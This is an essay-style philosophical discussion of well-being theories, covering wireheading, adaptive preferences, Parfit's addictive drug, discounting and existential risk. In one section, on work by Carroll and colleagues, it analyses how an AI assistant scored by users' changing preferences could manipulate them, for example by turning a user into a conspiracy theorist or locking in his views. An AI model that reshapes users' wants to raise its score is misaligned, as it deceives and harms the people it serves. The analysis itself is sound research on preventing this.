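Suppose Nora chose her electrode very carefully. She read the research, spent a month with the current on and a month with it off, and thought about the friendships and work she would be giving up. She still wants the glow more than anything else. She is getting what she wants most if actual wants count, and also if only informed preferences count, because she already has all the relevant information. Requiring her to know that her want has come true doesn't change this, since she does know. Requiring her goals to be about the world doesn't exclude her choice either, because her brain is part of the world and she wants it to be in the state the current produces.

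Under preference theory, wireheading is therefore a bad life only for people who want other things more. Still, a preference theorist can say that someone who dreads the electrode is better off without it, while a hedonist has to say that she would be better off with it if it gave her enough pleasure.

Defenders of preference theory see its verdict on Nora as a form of respect. Tomasik discusses the philosopher Toby Ord, who says he would accept a day of torture in return for ten years of happy life. Tomasik would vehemently refuse that trade himself, but he might let someone else accept it after careful thought, perhaps including a trial of the torture. He compares preference utilitarianism to the Golden Rule. He would want others to help him get what he cares about, even if something else would make him happier, so he thinks he should do the same for them.

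Respect gives us a reason to leave Nora alone, but it doesn't show that she has chosen well. We can respect a monk's decision to fast for two weeks while doubting that it does him any good. To show that the electrode benefits her, preference theorists need Railton's claim that what is good for people must be something that would appeal to them at least somewhat if they were rational and aware. Heathwood supports this claim with the example of Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is good for people and dutifully learns a vast amount about insects. He doesn't care about any of it and never will, and learning it seems to have done him no good. If someone replaced Nora's electrode with friends and a career, she might be in Henry's position, though she would also miss the glow.

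## What if wants are changed instead of the world?

Nora wanted the glow more than anything when she chose her electrode, so a preference theorist can say she is an unusual person who got what she wanted. The theory has more trouble when someone changes people's wants to make them easier to satisfy.

Suppose a villager wants clean drinking water, with a strength of 20, and has only a muddy pond. The formula for W adds up the strengths of satisfied wants and subtracts those of unmet ones, so this want lowers her score by 20. If the government lays a water pipe, the want adds 20 instead. If it persuades her to stop caring about clean water, the want disappears and contributes 0. If it can make her want pond water with a strength of 20, she scores as much as she would have with the pipe. The pond would still make her ill, and illness would frustrate other wants, so the government would have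 to change those too, and the more thoroughly it did so, the better the result would be according to the theory.

Changing people's wants instead of the world is preference manipulation, the counterpart of wireheading for theories based on wants. Persuading people not to want a pipe may cost far less than building one, so an official who wanted to satisfy as many wants as possible on a fixed budget might choose persuasion.

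### Wants that shrink to fit

Wants can also shrink without anyone planning it. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Philosophers call the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, a want that has adjusted to what is available. In Elster's account, the adjustment relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach, and people do not notice it happening.

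The economist Amartya Sen thinks that judging by satisfaction makes the very poor seem better off than they are, because people who have lived in hardship for a long time often stop wanting what they have no chance of getting. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes badly malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Sen and Nussbaum both conclude that we should look at what people are able to do and be, not only at whether they are satisfied.

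A preference theorist can reply that the women's earlier wants were uninformed. This is a good reply when the adaptation depends on ignorance, but some adapted wants persist when people are fully informed, and some seem unobjectionable. A keen runner whose knee gives out may come to prefer swimming, and few people would say she'd be better off still longing to run. Elster contrasted adaptation with "character planning", in which people deliberately change their own wants. The runner could have reached the same preference either way, so we can't tell from the preference alone which happened.

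Deliberately changing what someone wants doesn't always seem harmless, though. The philosopher Dale Dorsey imagines an Air Force pilot called Faith, who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the one remaining set of tests. She can take them or swallow a pill that makes her prefer to stay a pilot. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* points out that in either life she would want to be doing what she was doing. If all else is equal, both lives have the same welfare score, and if self-interest depends only on that score, she has as much reason to take the pill as to go into space.

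Many people will feel that Faith would let herself down by taking the pill. Some theories based on wants can support this view. Under the definition that Sidgwick considered, what counts is what she would want *now* with full information, and she now wants to be an astronaut. But a theorist who relies on present wants has to explain why they should count for more than future ones.

### The addictive drug

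In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes someone who offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes very painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

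Parfit calls a theory "summative" if it adds up desires the way the formula for W does. Suppose each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 30 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 20. After a year, the satisfied desires total 10,950, against 20 for the frustrated wish, so a summative theory implies that the drug has made your life much better. Even if we count the frustrated wish again every day, each day still adds 10. Parfit finds this implausible, and you don't have to be a hedonist to agree.

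Tomasik suggests that an addict's wish to be free of a craving can outweigh the craving, but this works only if the wish is stronger, and here it is weaker. Parfit considers ignoring any desire that people would prefer not to have. But someone in agony would prefer not to have their very strong desire to be out of that state, because without the desire the state would not be painful. If we ignored that desire, we would have to conclude that agony isn't bad for them.

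His own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, if you were one, to be cured. The morning cravings don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed that preference. This also explains why Parfit would choose fifty excellent years over an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, even though the long life would eventually contain more satisfied desires.

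Global preferences count against taking the drug in this case because you object to it both before and after the injection. But if a drug also made you glad to be an addict, your global preferences would depend on whether you had taken it. Parfit discusses a similar conflict on a smaller scale, in which he can go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear* and will be glad of whichever he chooses. He says that if he would be only mildly glad about the party but very glad about the play, reading the play gives him a better evening. By the same reasoning, if you would be mildly glad to have refused the second drug and very glad to have taken it, taking it gives you the better life.

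Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and offered a pill of this kind. The pill would replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would be more satisfied over his lifetime. John Rawls complained that theories which favour such an exchange treat us as "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for greater satisfaction.

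If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never want to hear the sermons, so he has no future want to neglect. A man with a bad tooth who avoids the dentist does neglect a future want, because he will want relief from toothache whether or not he goes.

### Does the pill replace the person?

Some preference utilitarians go further and argue that rewiring a person's wants thoroughly enough is like killing him and replacing him with someone else. They say this lets us disregard the new wants without disregarding the future in general. A woman who drinks heavily while pregnant harms a child who will exist whether or not she drinks, and who will have wants that brain damage frustrates. But if nobody forces Arneson to take the pill, the man who loves sermons never exists, so he has no wants to frustrate.

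The comparison with killing seems exaggerated. People survive falling in love, losing their faith and becoming parents, all of which can change what they want most. The pill might also leave Arneson's memories, intelligence and sense of humour unchanged. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) lists four components of a self in an artificial agent: memories of its own past, beliefs that include a model of itself, goals and evaluations, and the attribution of all these to itself. If people are similar, a change of goals alone leaves much of the self in place. A defender of the replacement view could answer that survival comes in degrees, and that the pill has to benefit Arneson enough to make up for the part of him that is lost. But a large enough benefit would then justify giving him the pill.

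Even if the pill did replace him, that alone would not make it wrong on a utilitarian theory. Utilitarians who simply add up satisfied wants have a reason to kill one person and create another whenever the second would be sufficiently better off. Most people find that conclusion at least as bad as the one about the pill. The argument therefore needs the further principle that it is good to satisfy the wants people have, but not good in itself to create new wants and satisfy them. This principle explains what is wrong with the addictive drug and the pond-water campaign, and it requires no claim about personal identity.

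One objection to the principle is that parents who introduce a child to music seem to benefit her by giving her a new want. Defenders can reply that she was already disposed to enjoy music, or that she will want enjoyment and friends anyway and music helps her get them. These replies cover most of what good parents do, but the first gives dispositions a role they didn't have in the simple theory. Defenders also have to decide how the principle applies to the wants of people who are not yet born.

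One might instead deny that we can compare Arneson's satisfaction before the pill with his satisfaction after it. The pill would then be neither better nor worse for him, and we would have no reason, for his sake, to stop him from swallowing it by accident. Anyone who thinks such different sets of wants within one life are incomparable will also find it hard to compare the wants of different people, which utilitarians need to do all the time.

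### Scoring a life by changing standards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formulate the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They ask what an AI assistant should aim for if its actions can change what its user wants. Parents and governments face the same question.

In this model, at each step the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a state of mind θ, which includes wants, beliefs and emotions. The assistant takes an action *a*, which may change both. Every state of mind has its own scoring function R_θ, which can score any action, including one taken while the person is in a different state of mind. People can therefore object in advance to something they would later welcome.

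Their main example is Bob. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his original standards, showing him conspiracy theories costs 100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards each further showing is worth 100. If we score each step by the standards Bob has at the time, influencing him at every one of H steps gives

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

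This is more than he scores if the system leaves him alone whenever H is greater than 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, this method favours making the change over a long enough period, because the original objection lowers the total score only once while the later gains keep adding up.

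Heathwood's theory based on actual wants works in much the same way, since it also goes by what the person wants at the time. A defender might say that if the numbers are right, becoming a conspiracy theorist really is good for Bob. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add scores over time and compare the original Bob's 100 with the later Bob's 100. If we let the original Bob increase his objection for longer periods, the later Bob could increase his enthusiasm in response, and so on without end. This reply is unlikely to persuade a preference theorist who uses the formula for W, because she has already accepted that we can add and compare the strengths of wants. She must either accept the result about Bob too or find a reason to leave his later wants out of the sum.

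One remedy, scoring every step by Bob's initial standards, makes the system leave him alone but can also entrench the views he starts with. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the system will keep him one and steer him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". A therapy chatbot that kept using the standards a client held at the first session might encourage habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

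Using a person's first standards does not even prevent unwanted influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would not be happy and would come to hate the life. By his first standards, the assistant should persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, although by his later standards each step makes him 10 units worse off.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria in all:

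| Criterion | Whose standards score each step? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step, because his first objection never counts |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Locks in whatever Bob began with; makes Derek a poet |
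| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the assistant | Leaves Bob alone, but still makes Derek a poet; gives no credit for helping people improve on the standards they would have reached anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Current standards, but the assistant must let them develop just as they would have without it | Rules out good influence along with bad, and often leaves nothing to do |
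| Myopic | Current standards, looking only one step ahead | Chooses clickbait that people enjoy now and resent later |
| Privileged | One chosen set, such as a person's informed preferences | Someone must first decide which set is right, and it may still favour a course like Derek's |
| Unanimous improvement | Every set the person could come to have must rate the assistant's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

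The criterion of unanimous improvement, which the paper calls ParetoUD, also excludes any passing course that another passing course beats by one set of standards and at least equals by all the others. It resembles a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own standards. Pettigrew objected that a nudge might pass by manipulating those standards, and suggested that she should approve of it both before and after. This test gives the right answer about Parfit's original drug, which you would reject at both times. Bob, however, objects to the conspiracy theories before the change and to their absence after it, so only doing nothing passes. A teacher or therapist whose job is to change how people see things might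 fail the test for the same reason.

Cautious criteria therefore avoid manipulation by giving up much of the good that influence can do. The other criteria allow influence, but sometimes the wrong kind. Another example suggests that no better formula exists. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. By her tired standards the first nudge scores −100, but it makes her energetic, and by her energetic standards each further nudge scores +100. Many people think that the trainer should nudge Diana and the system should leave Bob alone, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the scores can give both answers.

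Some people may think the trainer should leave Diana alone too, because she has a right not to exercise. But anyone who sees a difference between her and Bob has to explain it by something the scores don't measure. Perhaps it matters that Bob's new beliefs are false, that exercise is worth wanting and conspiracy theories are not, or that Diana's wants changed in a more acceptable way.

### Judging how a want arose

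Several papers from 2025 and 2026 explore the idea that it matters how a want changed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system's own operation forms the preferences it satisfies, it is shaping people instead of serving them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses what a system should do when people's moral judgements change over time. Later judgements should guide the system if people are still learning what they think, but not if the variation is random. The answers may look equally unstable in both cases, so we need to know what caused the change.

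A simple way to test whether a preference is settled is to ask the same question in different words. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people often endorse principles they have never seriously considered, and that they may agree to different extents with "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Someone whose answer depends on the wording may have no settled preference to satisfy. This test can expose wants that people make up on the spot, but not deeply adapted ones, because a villager who has stopped caring about clean water may give the same answer however the question is worded.

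Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to Carroll and colleagues. They think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so a criterion that usually recommends doing nothing is of little use. They propose that an AI system should try to improve people's lives within five limits:

- It should not set a person's urges, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values against one another.
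- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back on it.
- The system should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not make factual errors worse where those errors shape what the person wants.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

These limits distinguish some cases that the scores could not. The limit on factual error protects Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, and it allows the trainer to nudge Diana. Arneson's pill involves no false beliefs, and he would endorse it when looking back, but the limits exclude it because it changes too much too quickly. A gentler pill taken over thirty years would meet the limit on speed, but it would meet the limit on total change only if the designers allowed that much change.

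Kanwal and Tran leave open those amounts, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, and which baseline to use. They also admit that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is the wrong approach when their existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. This is a serious gap for adaptive preferences, because if the villager has already come to want little as a result of poverty, the limit on change protects those wants.

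Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on Sen and Nussbaum and avoids this by looking at a person's circumstances as well as at the change. Ruan does not count it as flourishing when a system becomes very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. The test is whether people have real alternatives, understand what is happening, can leave and can revise their aims. The villager has no alternative to the pond, so her contentment counts for little on this test, even if nobody set out to manipulate her. The runner who took up swimming had other options and could change her mind. Faith also has a real alternative and understands what the pill does, so whether her choice passes depends largely on whether she could later revise her aims.

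A preference theorist can adopt all of these tests as limits on what others may do to people and still believe that Arneson would be better off with the pill. She would then be forbidding something she thinks would benefit him. To deny that the pill benefits him at all, she has to let the origin of a want determine whether satisfying it adds to his well-being, as Sumner does when he requires people's standards to be their own. Two people could then want the same thing equally strongly and both get it, but only one of them would benefit.

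The preference theorist also needs to say which origins of wants are acceptable. Schools and parents often change children's wants, usually without asking, and we approve of much of it. It is hard to explain why teaching a child to love reading is better than teaching her to love obedience without saying that reading is more worth loving. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are not basic in any case, because people construct them from their reasons and values. If the villager wanted clean water because the pond made her children ill, a campaign that removed the want would leave that reason in place. But a theorist who appeals to that reason is no longer measuring the villager's good only by what she wants.

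## Does adding up happiness over time take care of future danger?

A villager who has stopped wanting clean water will still fall ill from the pond, and a hedonist can count that illness as a harm regardless of what the villager wants. But the future illness doesn't affect how she feels this evening, just as the crack in the dam doesn't affect the mood of the town below it. To account for either danger, a hedonist has to consider future happiness as well as present happiness.

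Momentary happiness is how good or bad people feel at a given time. Total happiness is the sum of those feelings over a person's life or a population's entire history. When we don't know how long that history will last, we can use the sum's expected value, called expected total happiness.

### From moments to totals

The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve. The area under the curve over any period would be the person's happiness in that period. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what we must assume to measure happiness this way. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad must leave the total unchanged, and making a moment feel better must never lower it. Replacing one part of an experience with a better part must also improve the whole, whatever comes before and after. If these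 assumptions hold, the total is the area under the curve, once the readings are on a suitable scale. The order of the moments then makes no difference, so a week that starts badly and ends well has the same total as its reverse.

A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, which may seem to contradict the last assumption. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the instrument would already record the difference as a lower reading during the walk.

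As the cold-water experiment suggested, people do not judge their past experiences by adding up moments. Among colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital, too, the length of the procedure barely correlated with their later ratings of it (0.03). Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction also neglect duration, remembering the intense pleasures and overlooking how long the milder misery lasted. A wireheaded person's opinion of the electrical stimulation might therefore differ from the sum of what she felt.

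To get from one person to a population, economists usually add up everyone's well-being at each time and then add up the times. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves writes this as

V = Σ_t Δ(t) · Σ_i w(i, t)

where w(i, t) is the well-being of person i at time t, and Δ(t) is the weight we give to that time. For a hedonist, w is pleasure minus pain. If later happiness counts as much as earlier happiness, Δ is 1 throughout.

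### Stimulate and Guard

A hypothetical government must choose between two policies for a population whose size stays constant as people die and others are born. Under Stimulate, everyone has a brain electrode and enjoys 10 units of happiness a year, but so few people look after dams and laboratories that there is a 5 percent chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone. Under Guard, people spend part of their time preventing disasters, so they enjoy 7 units a year, but the yearly risk is 0.5 percent.

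This year's score favours Stimulate by 10 to 7. To find the expected total, we multiply each year's happiness by the chance that anyone is still alive to enjoy it. If *u* is the yearly happiness of each person, *r* is the yearly risk, and we count the first year in full, the total for each place in the population is

u + u(1 − r) + u(1 − r)² + … = u/r

Stimulate therefore has an expected total of 10/0.05 = 200, and Guard has 7/0.005 = 1,400. The population lasts 20 years on average under Stimulate and 200 under Guard, which more than makes up for each year being less happy. But a government that counted only the next 17 years would still choose Stimulate, because Guard's expected total takes longer than that to overtake Stimulate's.

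Discounting can have the same effect as looking only a short way ahead. If we divide each year's happiness by 1 + d for every year we wait for it, the total becomes u(1 + d)/(r + d). The two policies have equal totals when d is 10 percent, and Stimulate has the higher total at any higher rate.

If machines take over the maintenance and cut the risk under Stimulate to 0.5 percent, its undiscounted total rises to 10/0.005 = 2,000, which is higher than Guard's.

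| What we count | Stimulate | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| This year only | 10 | 7 |
| Expected total, undiscounted | 200 | 1,400 |
| Expected total, discounted at 1 percent a year | 168 | 471 |
| Expected total, discounted at 12 percent a year | 66 | 63 |
| Expected total, undiscounted, if machines make Stimulate as safe as Guard | 2,000 | 1,400 |

Adding up happiness over time therefore gives hedonists a strong reason to care about danger, but it gives them a reason to reject wireheading only while wireheading is dangerous. In this example, Stimulate becomes the better policy once its yearly risk falls below about 0.7 percent, even though everyone still has an electrode.

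The expected total helps people choose between options, but it may differ greatly from the happiness they go on to enjoy. For example, if Stimulate lasted 200 years at its original level of risk, it would produce 2,000 units of happiness. Whether the risk itself made those people's lives worse is a separate question.

### Should later happiness count for less?

A discount rate of 10 percent is very high, and most of the usual reasons for discounting do not apply to happiness. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, discounts the costs and benefits of most public projects at 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years. It includes 2 percentage points because it expects people to become richer, so that an extra pound will do them less good. Another point is mainly for the risk that an unrelated catastrophe will disrupt the project. The remaining half point is for "pure time preference", giving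 less weight to well-being simply because it comes later.

Pure time preference is the only reason for discounting that is relevant to Stimulate and Guard. Their scores are already in units of happiness, so we do not need to adjust for what an extra pound will buy. The sum already includes the risk of catastrophe, so discounting for it would count it twice. A fixed allowance for catastrophe would also ignore the reason for choosing Guard, that it makes catastrophe less likely.

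The Treasury's guidance gives a plausible range of 0 to 1 percent for pure time preference. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends keeping the rate at 0.5 percent, though it says zero is also plausible and good evidence is scarce. CETEx, a research centre in London, argues for zero. Guard wins by a wide margin at all of these rates.

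Even at a discount rate of 0.5 percent a year, happiness a thousand years from now would count for less than a hundredth of the same happiness today. For projects lasting more than about 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials analyse the effects on welfare explicitly instead of relying on a standard rate.

A hedonist has little reason to accept pure time preference. For a hedonist, a toothache is bad because of how it feels, and a toothache in fifty years will hurt as much as the same toothache today. Kahneman and colleagues point out that total happiness does not depend on when someone calculates it. People may want pleasures sooner rather than later, but a hedonist need not give that preference any weight when adding up pleasure.

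The best argument for discounting is that it keeps totals finite. If a population were certain to last forever, 10 units a year and 7 units a year would both add up to infinity, so we could not use the totals to judge which was better. In the example, the constant risk of extinction already keeps the totals finite, but a hedonist who thinks a civilisation could become perfectly safe needs some other way to compare endless futures.

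### How much is a long future worth?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same reasoning to humanity's whole future. He supposes that our local supercluster of galaxies contains ten trillion stars and that about ten billion people could live around each. On these figures, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

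Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years would take up only 1% of a future lasting a billion. He therefore thinks it would be worth waiting more than ten million years to reduce existential risk (the risk that humanity is destroyed or its prospects are permanently ruined) by one percentage point. His argument also works for utilitarians who value satisfied desires or friendship instead of pleasure, as long as they add up people's well-being and do not discount it too heavily.

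Bostrom's figure depends on humanity having a good chance of a very long future once it has avoided the present dangers. *High risk, low reward* examines what follows if the danger continues. If every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life, because the danger returns in the next. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the expected value of the entire future after this century is only four times that of a single century.

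The same thing happens with the two policies if caution does not last. If the government can keep up Guard for only one year before returning to the dangerous version of Stimulate, the expected total is 7 + 0.995 × 200 = 206, only 6 more than if it had chosen Stimulate from the start.

A year of caution is worth more if the danger is about to pass. Suppose machines will make Stimulate safe from next year onwards. Choosing Guard this year gives 7 + 0.995 × 2,000 = 1,997, while choosing Stimulate gives 10 + 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,910. Many people who worry about extinction think humanity is in a similar position, with risks that are high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* disputes the evidence for this. A hedonist who adds up expected happiness will always give some weight to danger, but how much depends heavily on what comes after it.

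The answer also depends on whose happiness is counted. Greaves points out that using the economists' formula to compare populations of different sizes commits us to total utilitarianism, which holds that adding happy people makes a world better. Utilitarians who reject that view can still object to extinction because it would cut short the lives of people who already exist. Bostrom estimated that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, which he thought comparable to the harm done by poverty and disease.

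These utilitarians might disagree about Stimulate and Guard. Someone who would otherwise live another 40 years can expect about 254 units of happiness under Guard and 174 under Stimulate. Someone with only 15 years left can expect 101 under Guard and 107 under Stimulate, so Stimulate might be better for an elderly population.

### How dangerous would mass wireheading be?

Alexey Turchin and a co-author describe how widespread wireheading could cause a civilisation to decline. People absorbed in artificial pleasure might stop working, having children and looking after their health. New methods of stimulation could spread as instructions for making a drug or device at home, which would be much harder to stop than a shipment of heroin. Addicts also tend to seek ever stronger stimulation until it damages something they need to stay alive. In a 1976 experiment, researchers gave monkeys almost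 unlimited access to stimulant drugs, and most of those given cocaine or amphetamines survived less than five days.

The evidence about electrodes is weaker. Turchin points out that Olds and Milner killed the rats in their experiments to examine the brains, so the rats did not press the lever until they starved, as many writers claim. Rats in a later experiment did neglect their food and lose weight, but the researchers kept them alive.

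Turchin thinks wireheading is very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself. Most people avoid hard drugs even when they know how to get them, and natural selection would favour those who resisted wireheading. A society can also adapt if an addiction spreads slowly. People who seek many different artificial pleasures might live much as they do now, since few would want to spend all day pressing one button. The greater danger is that wireheading would contribute to the collapse of a society already under strain.

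Turchin does not estimate a yearly risk, so we cannot check whether the 5 percent in the example is realistic. A hedonist's case against mass wireheading depends on the yearly risk, which people could reduce. Machines might grow the food and repair the dams, while doctors limited the current to a safe level. Turchin's argument would weaken as the risk fell.

### Raising people's mood without fixing it

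In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026), the philosopher David Pearce argues that each person's mood tends to return to a typical level, or set-point, after good and bad events, and that we should use genetic engineering to raise that set-point. Under his proposal, people would be much happier and would still be interested in the world, able to think and motivated to act.

Suppose Nora's mood ranges from −3 on a terrible day to 5 on a wonderful one, and the treatment would raise that range to between 4 and 12. She would still feel worse on finding a crack in the dam than on finding it sound, so her feelings would still give her a reason to repair it, whereas an electrode that held her mood at 12 whatever happened would remove that reason.

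Pearce cites twin studies that attribute 40 to 60 percent of the variation in long-term well-being to genetic differences. He also observes that some people have very high set-points and still think clearly and have close relationships. When brain stimulation relieves severe depression, patients often return to work and take an interest in other people. These examples make it plausible that we could raise many people's moods safely. But the patients were recovering from an illness, and the cheerful people are within the normal human range, so neither group shows how far above that range a set-point could go.

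Pearce admits that the treatment could go wrong by increasing "liking" and eliminating "wanting". People would then feel content and do nothing, which he agrees would be an objectionable kind of wireheading. He thinks engineers can avoid this because different brain systems produce liking and wanting.

If they succeed, his proposal is better than both of the government's original policies. Suppose it gives people 9 units of happiness a year with a yearly risk of 0.5 percent. Its expected total is 9/0.005 = 1,800, compared with 1,400 for Guard and 200 for the dangerous version of Stimulate. But the safe version of Stimulate has a higher total, 2,000. A hedonist who wants people's moods to respond to events because this keeps them alert has no reason to insist on it once machines can watch for danger instead.

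Pearce also wants to preserve the richness and variety of people's lives. If variety makes life more pleasant, total happiness over time already includes that benefit. If he would keep variety even when a constant high was more pleasant, he must think something besides pleasure is good.

### Pleasure without lives

In a safe and technologically advanced civilisation, producing as much pleasure as possible might not involve people. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that maximising well-being could differ from maximising the number of worthwhile lives, though Bostrom writes as though they were much the same. At present, only living things feel pleasure, so we have to improve their lives to produce more of it. A future computer might instead endlessly repeat a simulation of the moment when a man proposes marriage and hears "yes", without simulating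 the rest of the relationship.

Friendship might also waste computing power, because a thousand simulated people who know one another must each have some idea of what the others are like, while a thousand solitary castaways need only perceive a few rocks and trees. If the castaways were almost as happy and took much less computing power, a hedonist would choose to simulate them instead. The most efficient source of pleasure might be a single experience of a butterfly drinking nectar, copied an astronomical number of times.

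Counting future danger does not rule this out. A prudent hedonist would set aside enough machines to repair the computers and watch for threats, and use everything else to produce pleasure. Crisp suggests that no amount of lesser enjoyment can make up for losing the best enjoyments. This might count against the butterflies, but it is a weaker objection to the proposal, which could be among the happiest moments in anyone's life.

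Another reply is that these experiences may be impossible, because perhaps only a being with memories, plans and a sense of its own past can feel pleasure. The same essay answers that our values should not depend on this happening to be true. Anyone who would oppose filling the universe with repeated moments if it *were* possible already believes that pleasure is not all that matters. This is a good answer to people who find the prospect appalling, but it gives the hedonists who would accept that prospect no reason to change their minds.

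Defining utility as preference satisfaction may not help either. A sophisticated simulated being might want to go on living, so switching it off would frustrate that preference. But designers could create beings with one easily satisfied want and no wish to go on living, then replace each one as soon as it got what it wanted.

A hedonist could instead say that pleasure counts only when it is part of something like a human life. This rules out the repeated proposal and the isolated moments of bliss, but the hedonist then has to explain why being part of a life makes pleasure valuable if nothing else about the life is good in itself. If the life has to be very much like a human one, the restriction could also exclude the pleasures of animals that have feelings but make no plans.

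## Do preferences protect a future that people discount or will not live to see?

A hedonist can include next century's pain in the total. A preference theorist must first decide whose preferences count, and from what time. If only the preferences people have now count, a man who cares little about what happens to him next year has preferences that do little to protect him then, and people who have not been born have no preferences to count.

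### Wants that people will have later

Tomasik considers someone who has unprotected sex with a stranger at a high risk of catching HIV. This person is doing what he most wants to do at the time, but Tomasik argues that utilitarians count people's later desires as well as their present ones. They must therefore weigh his desire for quick relief against his later desire not to live with AIDS. Suppose the first desire has a strength of 10, and that if he became infected he would wish he were healthy, with a strength of 1, every day for thirty years. Even a 1 percent chance of infection is then an expected loss of more than 100 units, whether or not he cares about it at the time.

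This calculation adds up daily wants, and the same method made Parfit's addictive drug look like a benefit. Someone who counts only wants about a life as a whole can reach the same verdict about this man, but only by counting his later view of his life as well as his present one.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, gives two more reasons for including later wants. It is good for people to save money they will need when they are older, even if they don't yet care about that. And if later wants do not count, how well someone's life goes depends on when we ask. Dietz imagines a woman who is about to be hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. If her later wants did not count, the claim that owning the book will make her life better would be false before the hypnosis and true afterwards, although it is about the same life.

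### Wants that lapse

People sometimes want something for their future that they will no longer want when the time comes. Heathwood imagines that he has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but that a week beforehand his taste changes permanently to easy listening. If every want he ever had counted, decades of wanting rock and roll would outweigh one week, and his friends should play music he no longer likes. Counting only his present wants would also be a mistake. If he wants to play pushpin (a simple children's game) today but will want poetry for the rest of his life, that would mean giving him pushpin for good.

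Heathwood's requirement that people still want a thing when they get it gives the right answer in both cases. This requirement also helps with future dangers, because what a man will want at seventy still counts even if he doesn't care about his old age when he is young.

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, asks whether people benefit from getting what they want when the desire and its object come at different times. Gary longs to live in Japan when he is 21. By 30 he has lost all interest, though he has nothing against the place, and his company sends him there for two years. Choo thinks that living there does not in itself benefit him. Helen enjoyed karaoke at university and did not care how well she sang. At 50 she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did sing well, that is good for her now.

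Choo explains the difference with two principles. A person benefits from something only at a time when she wants it, and she cannot benefit until all the conditions for the benefit have been met. At 21 Gary does not yet have what he wants, and at 30 he no longer wants it, so he never benefits. Helen wants to have sung well after she has already sung, so she benefits then. Choo admits that not everyone shares both intuitions. Forrester's *Concurrent awareness desire satisfactionism* implies that Helen does not benefit, since she does not know how well she sang.

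The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks that a want about the future can benefit someone before it comes true. A shooting becomes a killing only if the victim later dies, so later events can settle what an earlier one was. If Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be, then on Bruckner's view she already benefits in 2025. Choo objects that by the same reasoning she would have benefited in 1999, before she had the want, because it was already true that she would have it and that it would come true. But Bruckner can answer with Choo's own first principle. Eve did not yet have the want in 1999, so she could not have benefited then.

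### People who overweight the present

Counting later wants does not tell us how to settle disputes between a person's earlier and later selves. Economists have studied one such dispute closely. Many people give extra weight to whatever is happening now, a tendency called present bias. The usual model says that a person in period t ranks the possible futures by

U_t = v_t + β(δ · v_{t+1} + δ² · v_{t+2} + …)

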